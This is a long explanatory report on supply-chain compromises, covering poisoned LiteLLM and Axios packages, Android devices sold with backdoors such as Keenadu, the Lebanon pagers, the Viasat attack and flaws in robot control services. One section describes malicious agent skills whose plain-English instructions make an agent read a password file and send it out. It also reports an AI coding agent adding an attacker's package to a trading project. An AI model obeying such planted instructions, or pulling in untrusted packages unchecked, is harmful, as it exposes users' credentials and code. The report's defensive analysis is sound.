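LiteLLM said the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, and several later articles repeated a figure of under an hour. Snyk and Trend Micro put it at about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from the first upload until PyPI blocked the package. PyPI's figure is the best one to use because PyPI received the upload and imposed the block. The 40-minute figure is also too short because McMahon published the warning 69 minutes after the upload, and the first report reached PyPI ten minutes later.

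Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. The package normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were taking the newest version automatically. The number of affected organisations must be much smaller than the number of downloads, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

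#### What the attackers took

According to the official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) circulated in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, the malware collected server login keys, cloud and database credentials, cryptocurrency keys and users' command histories. Trend Micro reports that it also collected keys to AI services. The malware sent all this to the attackers and installed a backdoor that regularly checked for further programs to run.

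Someone who steals a customer's key to an AI service can run the model at the customer's expense and perhaps read data stored in the account. An ordinary access key does not let anyone change the model's weights, so the thief cannot use it to plant a backdoor in them. A stolen cloud credential may be more dangerous. If it allows changes to the storage from which a robot company distributes its models or updates, the thief could replace those files, and the damage would depend on what the robots check before installing them.

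The malware's backdoor came closer to giving attackers real control. A machine that runs LiteLLM as a gateway handles every request to the models and every response, so anyone who controlled that machine could read or alter both. There is no sign that this happened. When Snyk checked the address that the backdoor contacted, the address returned only links to YouTube, and Trend Micro found that the malware would ignore these. When Trend Micro wrote about the attack, it also knew of no public confirmation that anyone had successfully used the stolen credentials.

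Some stolen credentials give attackers control over a supplier, as the earlier theft from Trivy showed. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from one developer's machine and use them to poison that developer's packages, which then collect tokens from others. In the same campaign, a self-spreading program automated this cycle on npm and infected 28 packages in under a minute. TeamPCP also poisoned the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company, and the poisoned version stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

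### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated environments for scans and tests, a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and signed container images. LiteLLM (2026) admits that on 21 October the new process "built, signed and published" another malicious version.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a file that the company published by mistake on 27 May, which contained the master key to an experimental internal tool. Staff removed the file quickly and noted that they had to revoke the key, but nobody did. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, which stored a token belonging to the owner of all the company's code repositories. The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers.

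A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker pointed the release process at a malicious repository, then used one engineer's identity to start the release and another's to approve it. Restoring the device check would not have been enough, because the owner's token could have switched it off, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge.

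Mozilla.ai had recommended short-lived credentials tied to an approved build process, which PyPI calls trusted publishing, as a way to eliminate this kind of attack. These credentials prevent a thief from reusing a publishing token months later, but they do not protect a package if an attacker controls its build process, as one did with LiteLLM in October.

The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for about 1 hour 43 minutes. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access. This suggests the attacker wanted to use AI services at other people's expense rather than change how those services behave.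 No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

### PyTorch, Axios and Mistral

In December 2022, an attacker delivered malware to users of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, without stealing any of the project's credentials. PyTorch's experimental nightly version needed a component called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, a public package repository, and the standard installer preferred the public copy. For about five days, people who used that installer to get the nightly version on Linux received malware that collected system details and files, including login keys. The stable version was unaffected.

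Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web, has more than 100 million downloads a week. Vanderlee and Carrera report that in March 2026 a North Korean group tricked a maintainer, took over the account and released versions that depended on a malicious package, which Axios users had no reason to know about. npm removed the bad versions within three hours. Axios is usually downloaded about 1.8 million times in three hours, counting all versions, so the number of poisoned copies was at most that and probably far lower. Google helped affected customers in 13 countries. Tens of thousands of other packages depend on Axios, and the malicious update reportedly spread to several of them.

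Another campaign, in May 2026, poisoned more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was the Python client for connecting to the models of Mistral AI, a French developer. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models but was not affected this time, because it contacts the service directly without installing the client.

### How quickly people find malicious packages

Hijackings of popular packages tend to be discovered within hours, because so many people install the packages that someone soon notices a crash or a strange connection. Vanderlee and Carrera call these attacks noisy, and consider them easier to carry out than traditional supply-chain attacks but quicker to discover. A user who waited three days before installing any new release, as PyPI suggests, would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but not the XZ attack.

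Obscure malicious packages can stay available much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages from the npm, PyPI and RubyGems indexes and found that they were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. Many had names similar to those of popular packages, so that users who made a typing error would install them. The average covers only packages that someone eventually caught, and it predates today's automated scanning, so it is a poor guide to how long a hijacked LiteLLM or Axios would stay available in 2026.

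Vanderlee and Carrera also cite figures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, in which the number of malicious packages identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. This figure measures detections. PyPI says that most malware on its index arrives as new packages, which have no existing users, and one program can publish thousands of those. A separate count of successful hijackings of established packages would be more informative.

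### Add-on skills for AI agents

AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions on a computer, can load a new kind of package called a skill. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a task, sometimes with code. A malicious skill can contain ordinary malware, but it can also consist of plain English instructions that lead the agent to read a password file and send it elsewhere. A scanner that looks for malicious code may miss such instructions.

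*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and sorts 284 distinct attacks on agents into eight classes, one of which covers skills and supply chains. It stresses that malicious content may act long after it enters a system, so a test at installation could miss it. The sources match a defence to a specific attack in 660 cases, but the defence had been tested against that attack in only 278 of them (42%), and strong protection was uncommon even in those cases. The review counts methods described in the literature, including laboratory experiments, so it does not show how often people install malicious skills.

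Agents can also add ordinary malicious packages to a project. Vanderlee and Carrera relay a report that North Korean attackers uploaded cryptocurrency-themed packages. According to the report, an AI coding agent then helped write the change that added one of them to a legitimate trading project. The attackers did not need to compromise the agent or the project's maintainers, because the agent chose the package itself.

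## Devices compromised before they were sold

In the previous cases, attackers reached machines through an update or a download, usually after the owners had set them up. Some devices are sold with a backdoor already in their firmware. Their owners have no earlier clean state to restore, and a factory reset erases user data without removing the backdoor.

### Who makes a cheap connected device

Several companies usually work on a low-cost phone, tablet or TV box before a brand sells it. A chip maker, such as MediaTek in Taiwan, supplies the processor and the basic software that runs it. A contract designer builds a circuit board around that chip and offers the design to many brands. A firmware supplier adapts Android, whose core Google publishes as open source, to the board and adds the features the brand has ordered. The brand chooses the name, the case and the price. It may not have the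 firmware's source code or employ anyone who could read the firmware.

Google's *PHA Family Highlights* (2019) explains how a backdoor called Triada got into phones before they were sold. Some manufacturers wanted features that standard Android lacked, such as face unlock. They sent the whole system image, the operating-system file installed on every phone of a model, to an outside developer, who returned it with Triada inside. Google believes the developer was a vendor using the name Yehuo or Blazefire. A manufacturer who tested only the new feature would have had no reason to reject the image.

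Fyodor Yarochkin, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, blames a price war among firmware suppliers for phones being sold with malware already installed. In a report from The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Millions of Mobile Phones Come Pre-Infected With Malware, Say Researchers*, he says competition became so fierce that suppliers could no longer charge for firmware and needed another source of income. Trend Micro also describes a business that a group it calls Lemon Group built on infected devices. Yarochkin's explanation is plausible, but it rests on researchers' reading of the market and not on any supplier's accounts.

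Outsourced firmware can also expose many brands even when it contains no malware. In 2016, researchers found that firmware from one Chinese developer, Ragentek, left nearly 3 million cheap phones open to remote hijacking. According to IBTimes UK's *3 million low-cost Android phones found with secret rootkit*, the American brand BLU accounted for 26% of them, the largest share. The US digital rights group EFF examined a Dragon Touch tablet whose update software came from Adups, a company with a history of distributing malware. The tablet's version was clean, but it could still install any application from Adups' servers, and it returned after a factory reset. This gave a company that buyers had probably never heard of lasting control over the tablet.

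A brand that says it did not know what was in its firmware may well be telling the truth, but this is hard to check because some manufacturers install malware on purpose and others have concealed functions they added themselves.

### Keenadu

The best-documented recent case is Keenadu, a backdoor found mainly in Android tablets. Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer* reports that the company's researchers came across complaints from owners of Alldocube tablets that were contacting unfamiliar internet addresses. Alldocube publishes its firmware, so the researchers could examine it without buying a tablet. They found the backdoor in firmware dated 18 August 2023. The Hacker News (2026) dates Kaspersky's first disclosure to late December 2025, so discovery took about 28 months, or less if the owners' complaints count as discovery.

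Android normally stops one app from reading another's data. Keenadu gets around this because it is in a library that every app loads, so a copy runs inside each app. Its central part runs with the highest privileges on the device and can grant any app any permission, report the tablet's location and download further modules.

#### How it got into signed firmware

All the Alldocube firmware that Kaspersky examined had valid signatures. An intruder who controlled only the update server could not have produced them, because the signing keys should not be on that server. Kaspersky also found the malicious code in the firmware's source repository, as a ready-made library in a folder for MediaTek's proprietary software. The library's name suggested a MediaTek component, but MediaTek has no such component. Anyone who built firmware from that repository would have compiled the backdoor into it and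 then signed the result.

Kaspersky concludes that someone very probably inserted the library at the build stage, and that the brands may not have known. The evidence for insertion at the build stage is strong, but the brands' ignorance is more of a guess, since nobody has publicly identified who put the library in the repository.

Before Kaspersky's investigation, Alldocube acknowledged malware in one of its tablet models, but it kept releasing infected firmware for the iPlay 50 mini Pro after that statement. The first firmware for a related model made for high-quality Netflix streaming, dated November 2023, was clean, but every later version up to May 2024 contained the Keenadu backdoor. A buyer could have inspected this tablet thoroughly on delivery, correctly approved it, and then received the backdoor in an official update.

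#### Two and a half months of silence

To learn what the backdoor was for, Kaspersky's researchers sent the attackers' server a message that imitated an infected tablet. The server replied only with a time for the next contact, two and a half months later, and sent no modules. It sent modules only after that much time had passed since a tablet's first activation, so the researchers had to make their simulated tablet look older. Kaspersky thinks the delay was meant to hinder analysis and detection.

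A company that tried out new tablets for a month would have seen no misbehaviour except some encrypted messages to an unknown server. Reading the binary would have shown that the attackers could run whatever they liked on the tablet, but not what they would run, because the modules were on a server and could change at any time. When Doctor Web, another Russian security company, published an analysis of one module, the server began deleting that module from infected devices.

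Keenadu also stays inactive if the device is set to a Chinese language and time zone, or if the device lacks Google's app store or its associated services. A factory in China that tested tablets with local settings would not have activated it.

The modules that Kaspersky obtained clicked on advertisements, claimed fees for app installations and redirected searches in Chrome. The attackers signed these modules with their own key, and the backdoor checks that signature, which stops a rival from controlling it.

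#### Removal

Owners cannot delete Keenadu from the shared library, because Android protects that part of the system from changes and the tablet would not start without the library, so they need clean firmware. Notebookcheck's *Alldocube confirms critical security flaws in several tablets* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Alldocube listed four affected models and attributed the problem to security flaws in its supply chain, without further explanation. Alldocube sent out corrected firmware by 4 March, and Kaspersky found no infection in the new versions that Alldocube supplied. Owners still had to get the fix from the same company, through the same kind of update that had carried the backdoor.

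#### What Kaspersky's numbers count

In February 2026, Kaspersky (2026) reported detecting Keenadu on more than 13,000 devices. Markovic (2026) reports in *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* that the figure for the first ten months of the year was over 220,000. Both figures count only detections among Kaspersky's own users, so they leave out everyone without its software. The United States, for example, has banned sales of Kaspersky's products since 2024.

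The sixteenfold rise in the count may overstate the growth in infections. Kaspersky had only recently identified Keenadu when it published the first figure, and better recognition of its variants would raise the count even if no more infected tablets were shipped. Publicity may also have led worried owners to install a scanner. The true number of infected devices could be far higher than 220,000, but these figures are not enough to calculate it reliably.

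Sophos, a British security company, independently found Keenadu on more than 500 devices by 4 March 2026. The devices included nearly 50 models in 40 countries, from brands including BLU, Doogee, Gigaset and Ulefone. None was an Alldocube, and the malicious code was in the home-screen app rather than the shared library. Sophos and Kaspersky evidently saw different parts of the same problem. Alldocube may have become the best-known victim partly because it let anyone download its firmware, while Kaspersky did not name the other brands it had notified.

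Markovic says that monthly detections of all preinstalled Android malware grew more than 2.5 times in a year. But the monthly totals in すまほん!!'s *出荷時からマルウェア入りのAndroid端末が急増。なんと月91万台に* (2026), a Japanese news report based on Kaspersky's chart, show slower growth. They rise from 410,334 devices in November 2025 to a peak of 917,586 in August 2026, then fall to 678,863 in October. The peak is about 2.2 times the November 2025 total, and the October total is about 1.7 times it.

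### Triada, BADBOX 2.0 and Midnight Mimosa

Keenadu is newer than Triada, the other main family, and probably smaller. Kaspersky found either Keenadu or Triada on 88% of the devices with preinstalled malware that it detected from January to October 2026. If the August figure of 917,586 infected devices is taken as the minimum for that period, 88% is about 807,000. Subtracting 220,000 for Keenadu leaves well over half a million devices with Triada, assuming devices were counted the same way for each figure.

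When researchers first described Triada in 2016, it was an app that used flaws in older versions of Android to take control of a phone. Google then improved both Android and its malware scanner. Better security on finished phones gave criminals a reason to attack the phones' suppliers, and by the summer of 2017 Triada's developers had moved into the system image. Newer versions of Android protect the system files even from a user with full privileges. Kaspersky's *Triada strikes back* points out that this has helped the attackers, since nobody can remove malware that was already there when the protection took effect.

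The 2025 version came on counterfeits of well-known phones sold in online marketplaces. In every case Kaspersky knew of, the firmware's name differed from the official one by one letter. Kaspersky's *Trojan embedded in fake Android smartphones* says the shops probably didn't know the phones were infected. Earlier versions had mostly displayed advertisements and signed users up for paid subscriptions, but this one took over messaging and social media accounts, intercepted text messages and replaced the destination address when a user sent cryptocurrency. It had stolen more than $264,000 since June 2024.

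BADBOX 2.0 is the largest known case. It infected mostly unbranded Android devices, such as TV boxes, tablets and projectors. The American security company HUMAN put the number at more than 1 million in March 2025. The FBI warned of millions of infected devices in June, and in July Google sued the unidentified operators, alleging that they had compromised more than 10 million. These figures come from organisations that see different parts of the traffic, so they are poor evidence of tenfold growth in four months. The FBI said that some of the devices were infected after sale, when they downloaded required apps during set-up.

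NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, has seen similar malware in Android TVs and TV boxes in Finnish homes. It says that in many cases the code had been on the device since manufacturing.

In October 2026 the Romanian security company Bitdefender described another malware family, Midnight Mimosa, which it had found on thousands of phones in more than 150 countries over about two years (Antoniuk, 2026, *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware*). Many were imitations of Samsung phones and iPhones, and one that the researchers examined cost about $180. A preinstalled app quietly installed others, disguised as weather or note-taking apps, which loaded real advertisements in invisible windows. The preinstalled app sometimes switched off Google's app store during an installation, then switched it back on.

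Bitdefender could not determine who planted Midnight Mimosa. Some of the firmware had signing certificates in the name of Shenzhen Zediel, a Chinese electronics company, but Bitdefender says this does not show that the company made the malware or knew about it. A manufacturer, a firmware supplier or even a logistics company could have added it. *Some cheap Android phones are shipping with malware baked in* (Oberoi, 2026) names Doogee and Cubot among the affected brands. Doogee is also on Sophos's list for Keenadu, so at least one brand has sold phones with two different families of preinstalled malware. That would be unsurprising if Doogee bought its firmware from several cheap suppliers, though nobody has shown that it did.

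#### Why so much access led mostly to advertising fraud

Most known operators of these backdoors have made their money from fake clicks on advertisements and from proxy networks, which charge strangers to route traffic through a household's internet connection so that it seems to come from there. Keenadu's operators could also have read private messages or disabled every infected tablet, and Markovic notes that infected devices can be used to flood websites with traffic. Kaspersky's *Security Week 2649* says the company's November report describes no targeted attacks on organisations, although the malware would allow them.

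Advertising fraud makes money only while the owner keeps using a working device, so these operators have a reason to be restrained, as the SolarWinds spies did. But someone else may end up using the same access. Kaspersky found that BADBOX had installed Keenadu modules on some devices, and concluded that the operators of BADBOX and Triada had carried out a joint attack in 2022. It warns against treating all the families as one group, because two families' separate links to BADBOX do not show that they are linked to each other. Still, criminals who already share access with one another might also sell it to a government.

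### The pagers and radios in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group, exploded at almost the same time. Handheld radios exploded the next day. Within days, Lebanon's health ministry had counted at least 37 dead, including two children, and about 3,000 injured. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

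The pagers sold to Hezbollah are the clearest known case of a supplier using compromised devices to cause physical harm. Hezbollah had adopted pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. The pagers carried the name of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese manufacturer, which said that a company in Budapest called BAC Consulting had made this model under licence. Hungary's government said that BAC was only a trading intermediary and had no factory in the country. The *New York Times*, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two other shell companies were used to hide the connection. According to the *Washington Post*, the saleswoman who offered Hezbollah the pagers had previously represented Gold Apollo and knew nothing of the plot.

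Reuters reported that Hezbollah checked pagers it had bought by passing them through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm. Some members noticed something odd in how the pagers performed, but the group did not treat it as a serious security problem and was still handing them out hours before the explosions. Searching online would not have helped much, because the planners had created false shops, pages and posts to give the product a commercial history.

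The radios carried the name of Icom, a Japanese company. Icom said it had stopped making the model about ten years earlier and could not tell whether the radios were genuine. The *Washington Post* reported that Israel began sending the radios into Lebanon in 2015 and for nine years used them only to listen to Hezbollah. If so, Hezbollah had the radios for years without finding their more dangerous function.

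Netanyahu's acknowledgement and the explosions establish the basic facts. The details of the deception are less certain, because many come from anonymous officials who may have wanted to impress or mislead. The case shows that a state can create a convincing supplier for one buyer and defeat that buyer's checks, but it isn't evidence that ordinary consumer goods contain hidden means of causing injury. Hezbollah had ordered about 5,000 pagers, and the attackers altered the hardware for this one customer. Altering the hardware of millions of devices would be much harder than adding a library to their shared firmware.

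### From cheap tablets to robots and vehicles

There are good reasons to doubt that we can infer much about robots or industrial machines from Keenadu. The price war that Yarochkin describes matters less for a robot that costs thousands of dollars, because its manufacturer can pay for firmware. Buyers of factory equipment negotiate contracts, order fewer models and often keep engineers on site. Their machines may also have separate safety controllers, which a compromised display or modem cannot override. Keenadu also does not start without Google's app store, and most robots do not need an app store.

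But the two markets overlap. The FBI's warning about BADBOX 2.0 listed entertainment systems that owners add to their cars. TechRadar's *Millions of Android phones are shipping with malware already installed* reports that the problem Trend Micro found had spread to watches and televisions. Some service robots use an Android tablet as their screen, and a compromised tablet might expose customers' data or send false orders to the rest of the robot. Proxy network operators can also make money from any machine with an internet connection, even if nobody looks at advertisements on it. Expensive products can contain the same software as cheap ones, as happened with the Treck library.

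Organisations do not always buy more carefully than households. Kaspersky reports several cases in the past year in which organisations found preinstalled malware on phones they had bought in bulk for staff, often when they first installed security software. It recommends testing samples before placing a large order, but adds that a dishonest supplier may send clean ones. If 50 of 1,000 phones are infected, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including at least one infected phone, but if the supplier chooses the sample, the chance may be zero.

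There are no public reports of Keenadu, Triada or Midnight Mimosa in delivery robots or industrial machines, but this is only weak evidence that such machines are clean. Kaspersky and Sophos counted infections using security apps that customers had installed on their phones and tablets. Almost nobody can install such an app on a robot, so these counts would not include a robot whose firmware left the factory with a similar backdoor.

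## Attacks and accidents in central control services

In the cases described so far, somebody altered the software or hardware that customers received. But many connected devices also receive commands from a central service, and an attacker who can use that service may not need to alter anything.

### How a central service commands a device

A typical home robot connects to its maker's server when it starts, and stays connected. The owner's phone app controls it through that server:

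1. The app logs in and receives an access token that identifies the user.
2. When the owner presses a button, the app sends the command and the token to the server.
3. The server checks that this user owns this robot.
4. The server passes the command to the robot, which carries it out because it came from the server.

The robot does not check who issued a command. If the server skips the ownership check, or an intruder gets into the operator's control system, the robot receives a valid command over its normal connection. Its firmware still matches the published digest, and an inspector who took it apart would find no tampering. Encryption and certificate checks stop an outsider from impersonating the server, but not from misusing the real one. Trend Micro's *Distributed Energy Generation Gateway (In)Security*, which examined devices that connect solar equipment to the internet, found that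 many vendors encrypted the traffic and checked certificates thoroughly, which would still leave their devices exposed to this kind of misuse.

The possible harm depends on what the service can do. Some services can only read data, such as camera images, maps and locations, so an intruder can spy but cannot move anything. Others can send ordinary commands, such as driving forward or switching off, though safety functions on the device may still block dangerous commands. A service that can replace the device's software can remove those safety functions. Buyers do not always know which kind of access a supplier has, which is why Oslo's transport operator tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus in 2025.

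These kinds of access can overlap. If one of the ordinary commands is "run this program", anyone who can send it can in effect replace the software.

### Viasat

Viasat, an American company, sold broadband in Europe through a satellite called KA-SAT. It had bought the business from the French operator Eutelsat, whose Italian subsidiary Skylogic still ran the ground network during a transition period. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of customers' modems stopped working.

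According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in to a private network from outside. They moved through the management network to the part that operates the modems, and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. These commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so they could no longer join the network.

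Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, gave more detail at a conference in August 2023. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that the attackers failed to log in several times on the evening before the invasion, then found a credential that worked. Colaluca said Viasat still did not know how they gained this initial access, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. The company had ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and had considered whether an insider was involved.

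The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems (33% to 41%), most of which dropped off within about 45 minutes. They all belonged to one consumer section of the network. Viasat says that the government and mobile customers it managed directly, who used the same satellite, were unaffected, so dividing the network limited the damage. Still, Ruben Santamarta, a Spanish security researcher who examined one of the attacked modems, told the journalist Valentino that an attacker should not be able to compromise a whole network from a single point of access.

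#### A command that ran a program

Viasat's first account was puzzling because ordinary management commands should not be able to wreck a modem. In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022) proposed that the attackers had used the management system to send the modems a wiper, a program that erases a device's storage. They had found a likely candidate, uploaded to VirusTotal from Italy three weeks after the attack. Viasat then confirmed that the attackers had used a legitimate management command to run this program on the modems.

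It is less clear whether the attackers also used the update system. Viasat's 2022 report found no evidence that they had used its standard update processes, but according to The Record's account of the 2023 talk, they delivered the wiper from a server that sent software updates to modems. Both could be true if the attackers used the server without following the normal update procedure, but the public accounts are too brief to settle the matter.

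Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen call the Viasat attack a supply-chain attack, while Viasat told CyberScoop that it does not see it as one. Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with the modems or their firmware before the attack. But for customers who depended on Viasat's network, the damage came through a supplier.

#### Keeping the modems offline

The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so disconnected modems could not reconnect. Such attacks continued for several weeks. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University told Valentino that there was no empirical evidence for Viasat's claim that modems had produced malicious traffic, since a wiped modem cannot send anything. But Viasat dates the first such traffic to 03:02 UTC, more than an hour before the mass disconnection, so modems that the attackers had not yet wiped could have sent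 it.

Viasat says a factory reset can fully restore the modems, and some recovered through over-the-air updates. But modems that could not join the network could not receive those updates, and Viasat usually had no direct contact with the customers, who had bought the service from distributors. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

On 10 May 2022 the US, the UK and the EU blamed Russia. In *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, Blinken (2022) said the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control, and described the effects elsewhere in Europe as spillover.

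#### The wind turbines

The spillover affected 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Many reports place them all in Germany, but Enercon's statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* places them in central Europe. Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of the turbines when their modems failed. The turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode, and grid operators could still reduce their output.

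Reconnecting the turbines took weeks. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that just over half were back online by 22 March. The share passed 95% only on 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack. Technicians had to replace hardware at the sites or set up a mobile connection, and many wind farms had no backup link. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

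### DJI's robot vacuums

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that identified him as its owner. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), the servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries.

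Azdoufal could see live camera feeds, switch on microphones and view floor plans of strangers' homes. TechRadar reports that he could also control the vacuums, but none of these reports says that he could replace their software. The figure of 7,000 robots is uncertain, because a social media post that Popular Science reproduces gives a total of more than 10,000.

Azdoufal took his findings to the news site The Verge, which contacted DJI. The company says it had already found the flaw in an internal review in late January, and that it fixed the problem with two automatic patches, on 8 and 10 February. The central design that exposed thousands of homes at once also let DJI protect them all within days, whereas some manufacturers took years to deal with the Treck flaws. DJI later promised a $30,000 reward, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).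 The repair may have been incomplete at first, as TechSpot reports that Azdoufal found further weaknesses, one so serious that The Verge withheld the details.

TechSpot also notes that the maker, and possibly its employees, can have this kind of access to customers' homes with the right credentials. The patches removed Azdoufal's access, but there is no reason to think DJI gave up its own.

### Unitree's robots

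In March 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, came with an undocumented remote access service. Anyone with the right key could look through the cameras of any connected robot, drive it or log in to its onboard computer. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal disclosure, adds that an intruder could use the robot to enter the owner's private network.

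SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that, according to the service's records, 1,919 robots had connected to it at some point, but only two were active when the researchers looked. An intruder could probably have commanded only those two that day, though the total indicates better how many robots had a working connection over the years.

TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* prints the company's reply. Unitree calls the problem a vulnerability and denies that it was a backdoor. It says the service was meant to let users control their robots remotely, the Go1 is offline by default, and hackers had illegally obtained a key managed by an outside cloud company. It also argues it hid nothing, because users could log in to the robot and see the files.

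This last argument is weak, since few owners inspect the files on a robot's internal computer, and AHA! says that Unitree never asked them to opt in. The claim that few robots were online fits the researchers' own count. Nobody disputes what the key could do, and Unitree says the hackers used it to modify both programs and data. The technical evidence cannot settle whether the backdoor was intentional. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes US congressman John Moolenaar calling it an intentional breach of national security, but none of the published findings establishes this.

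Unitree launched the service in October 2021. Someone reported a suspected backdoor to the company in December 2023, and the full disclosure came 15 months later. Unitree then disabled the key within about three days and shut the service down on 29 March 2025.

Unitree said that its newer robots did not use this service. In September 2025, though, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw in four newer models, including two humanoids. It lets an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Because the attack would have to spread from robot to robot, it would reach robots in the same warehouse much more easily than robots across a continent. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July, and said on 29 September that it had completed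 most of the fixes. The article also reports that another researcher, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, found Unitree robots sending undisclosed data to servers in China, potentially including sound and images.

### Reach without an intruder

#### CrowdStrike

Accidents, as well as attacks, can show how far a central service reaches. CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers, and regularly sends it data files describing new threats. In July 2024 a faulty file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. TechTarget reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

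This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. CrowdStrike's software was installed on at least this many machines, since any that were switched off when the file went out would not have crashed.

CrowdStrike could not send out the repair the way it had sent out the faulty update. According to GeekWire, the fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file. Microsoft released a tool that administrators could run from a USB stick. If each repair took 15 minutes, an invented but modest figure, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work.

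Some customers asked why they could not test the file first. One, quoted in Channel Futures' *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*, said his company did not let even Microsoft push updates to its computers automatically. Sending the file to a small group of machines first would probably have revealed the fault, because it crashed computers. A malicious file that waited two weeks before acting, as the SolarWinds backdoor did, could have passed the same test.

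#### Deye's inverters

An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and the grid use. In November 2024, some American homeowners found that their inverters had stopped working and were showing an error message. Deye, a Chinese company that also supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark, made the inverters. A competitor, EG4 Electronics (2024), said the messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests a dispute over who could sell Deye's products in the United States.

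Many reports say Deye switched the inverters off remotely, but in heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the company says that nobody controlled them remotely and that only "a few inverters" showed a message. Deye says each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised and automatically shows the message if the check fails, which is meant to prevent the use of models without US safety certification. Sol-Ark blamed unauthorised sales and said it had no control over Deye's actions.

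Deye's explanation does not rule out central control. If the inverter checks its authorisation with a server, the company can disable it by changing the server's response, without sending a command. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that the check depends on a server. But BornCity is a blog relaying other people's reports, and Deye says that only the United States was affected. Because there is no reliable count, the case is better evidence that a maker can build in a function that stops equipment customers have already bought and installed than of how many inverters Deye could disable.

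#### From homes to the grid

Inverters supply a growing share of Europe's electricity. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reports that a handful of Chinese manufacturers supplied the inverters for more than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity. Christoph Podewils, who heads an association of European solar manufacturers whose members compete with the Chinese companies, says that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough for major disruption. Experts cited in a 2025 Reuters report, carried by TechCentral, put the figure at 3 to 4 gigawatts. DW found no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

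The Viasat attack cut the remote link to more than 10 gigawatts of wind turbines, but the turbines kept generating. Podewils's figure instead concerns an attacker who could shut down the solar inverters. The effect of a shutdown would depend on the time of day, because solar panels produce nothing at night.

### How long an attacker could keep control

| Event | Devices | Central access | Repair |
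|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | 40,000–45,000 modems | command that ran a wiper | resets, updates and nearly 30,000 replacements |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | faulty data file | mostly by hand |
| Deye, 2024 | "a few", according to Deye | disputed | Sol-Ark offered discounted replacements |
| Unitree Go1, 2025 | 1,919 over time, two active | data, commands and program changes | new key, then service shut down |
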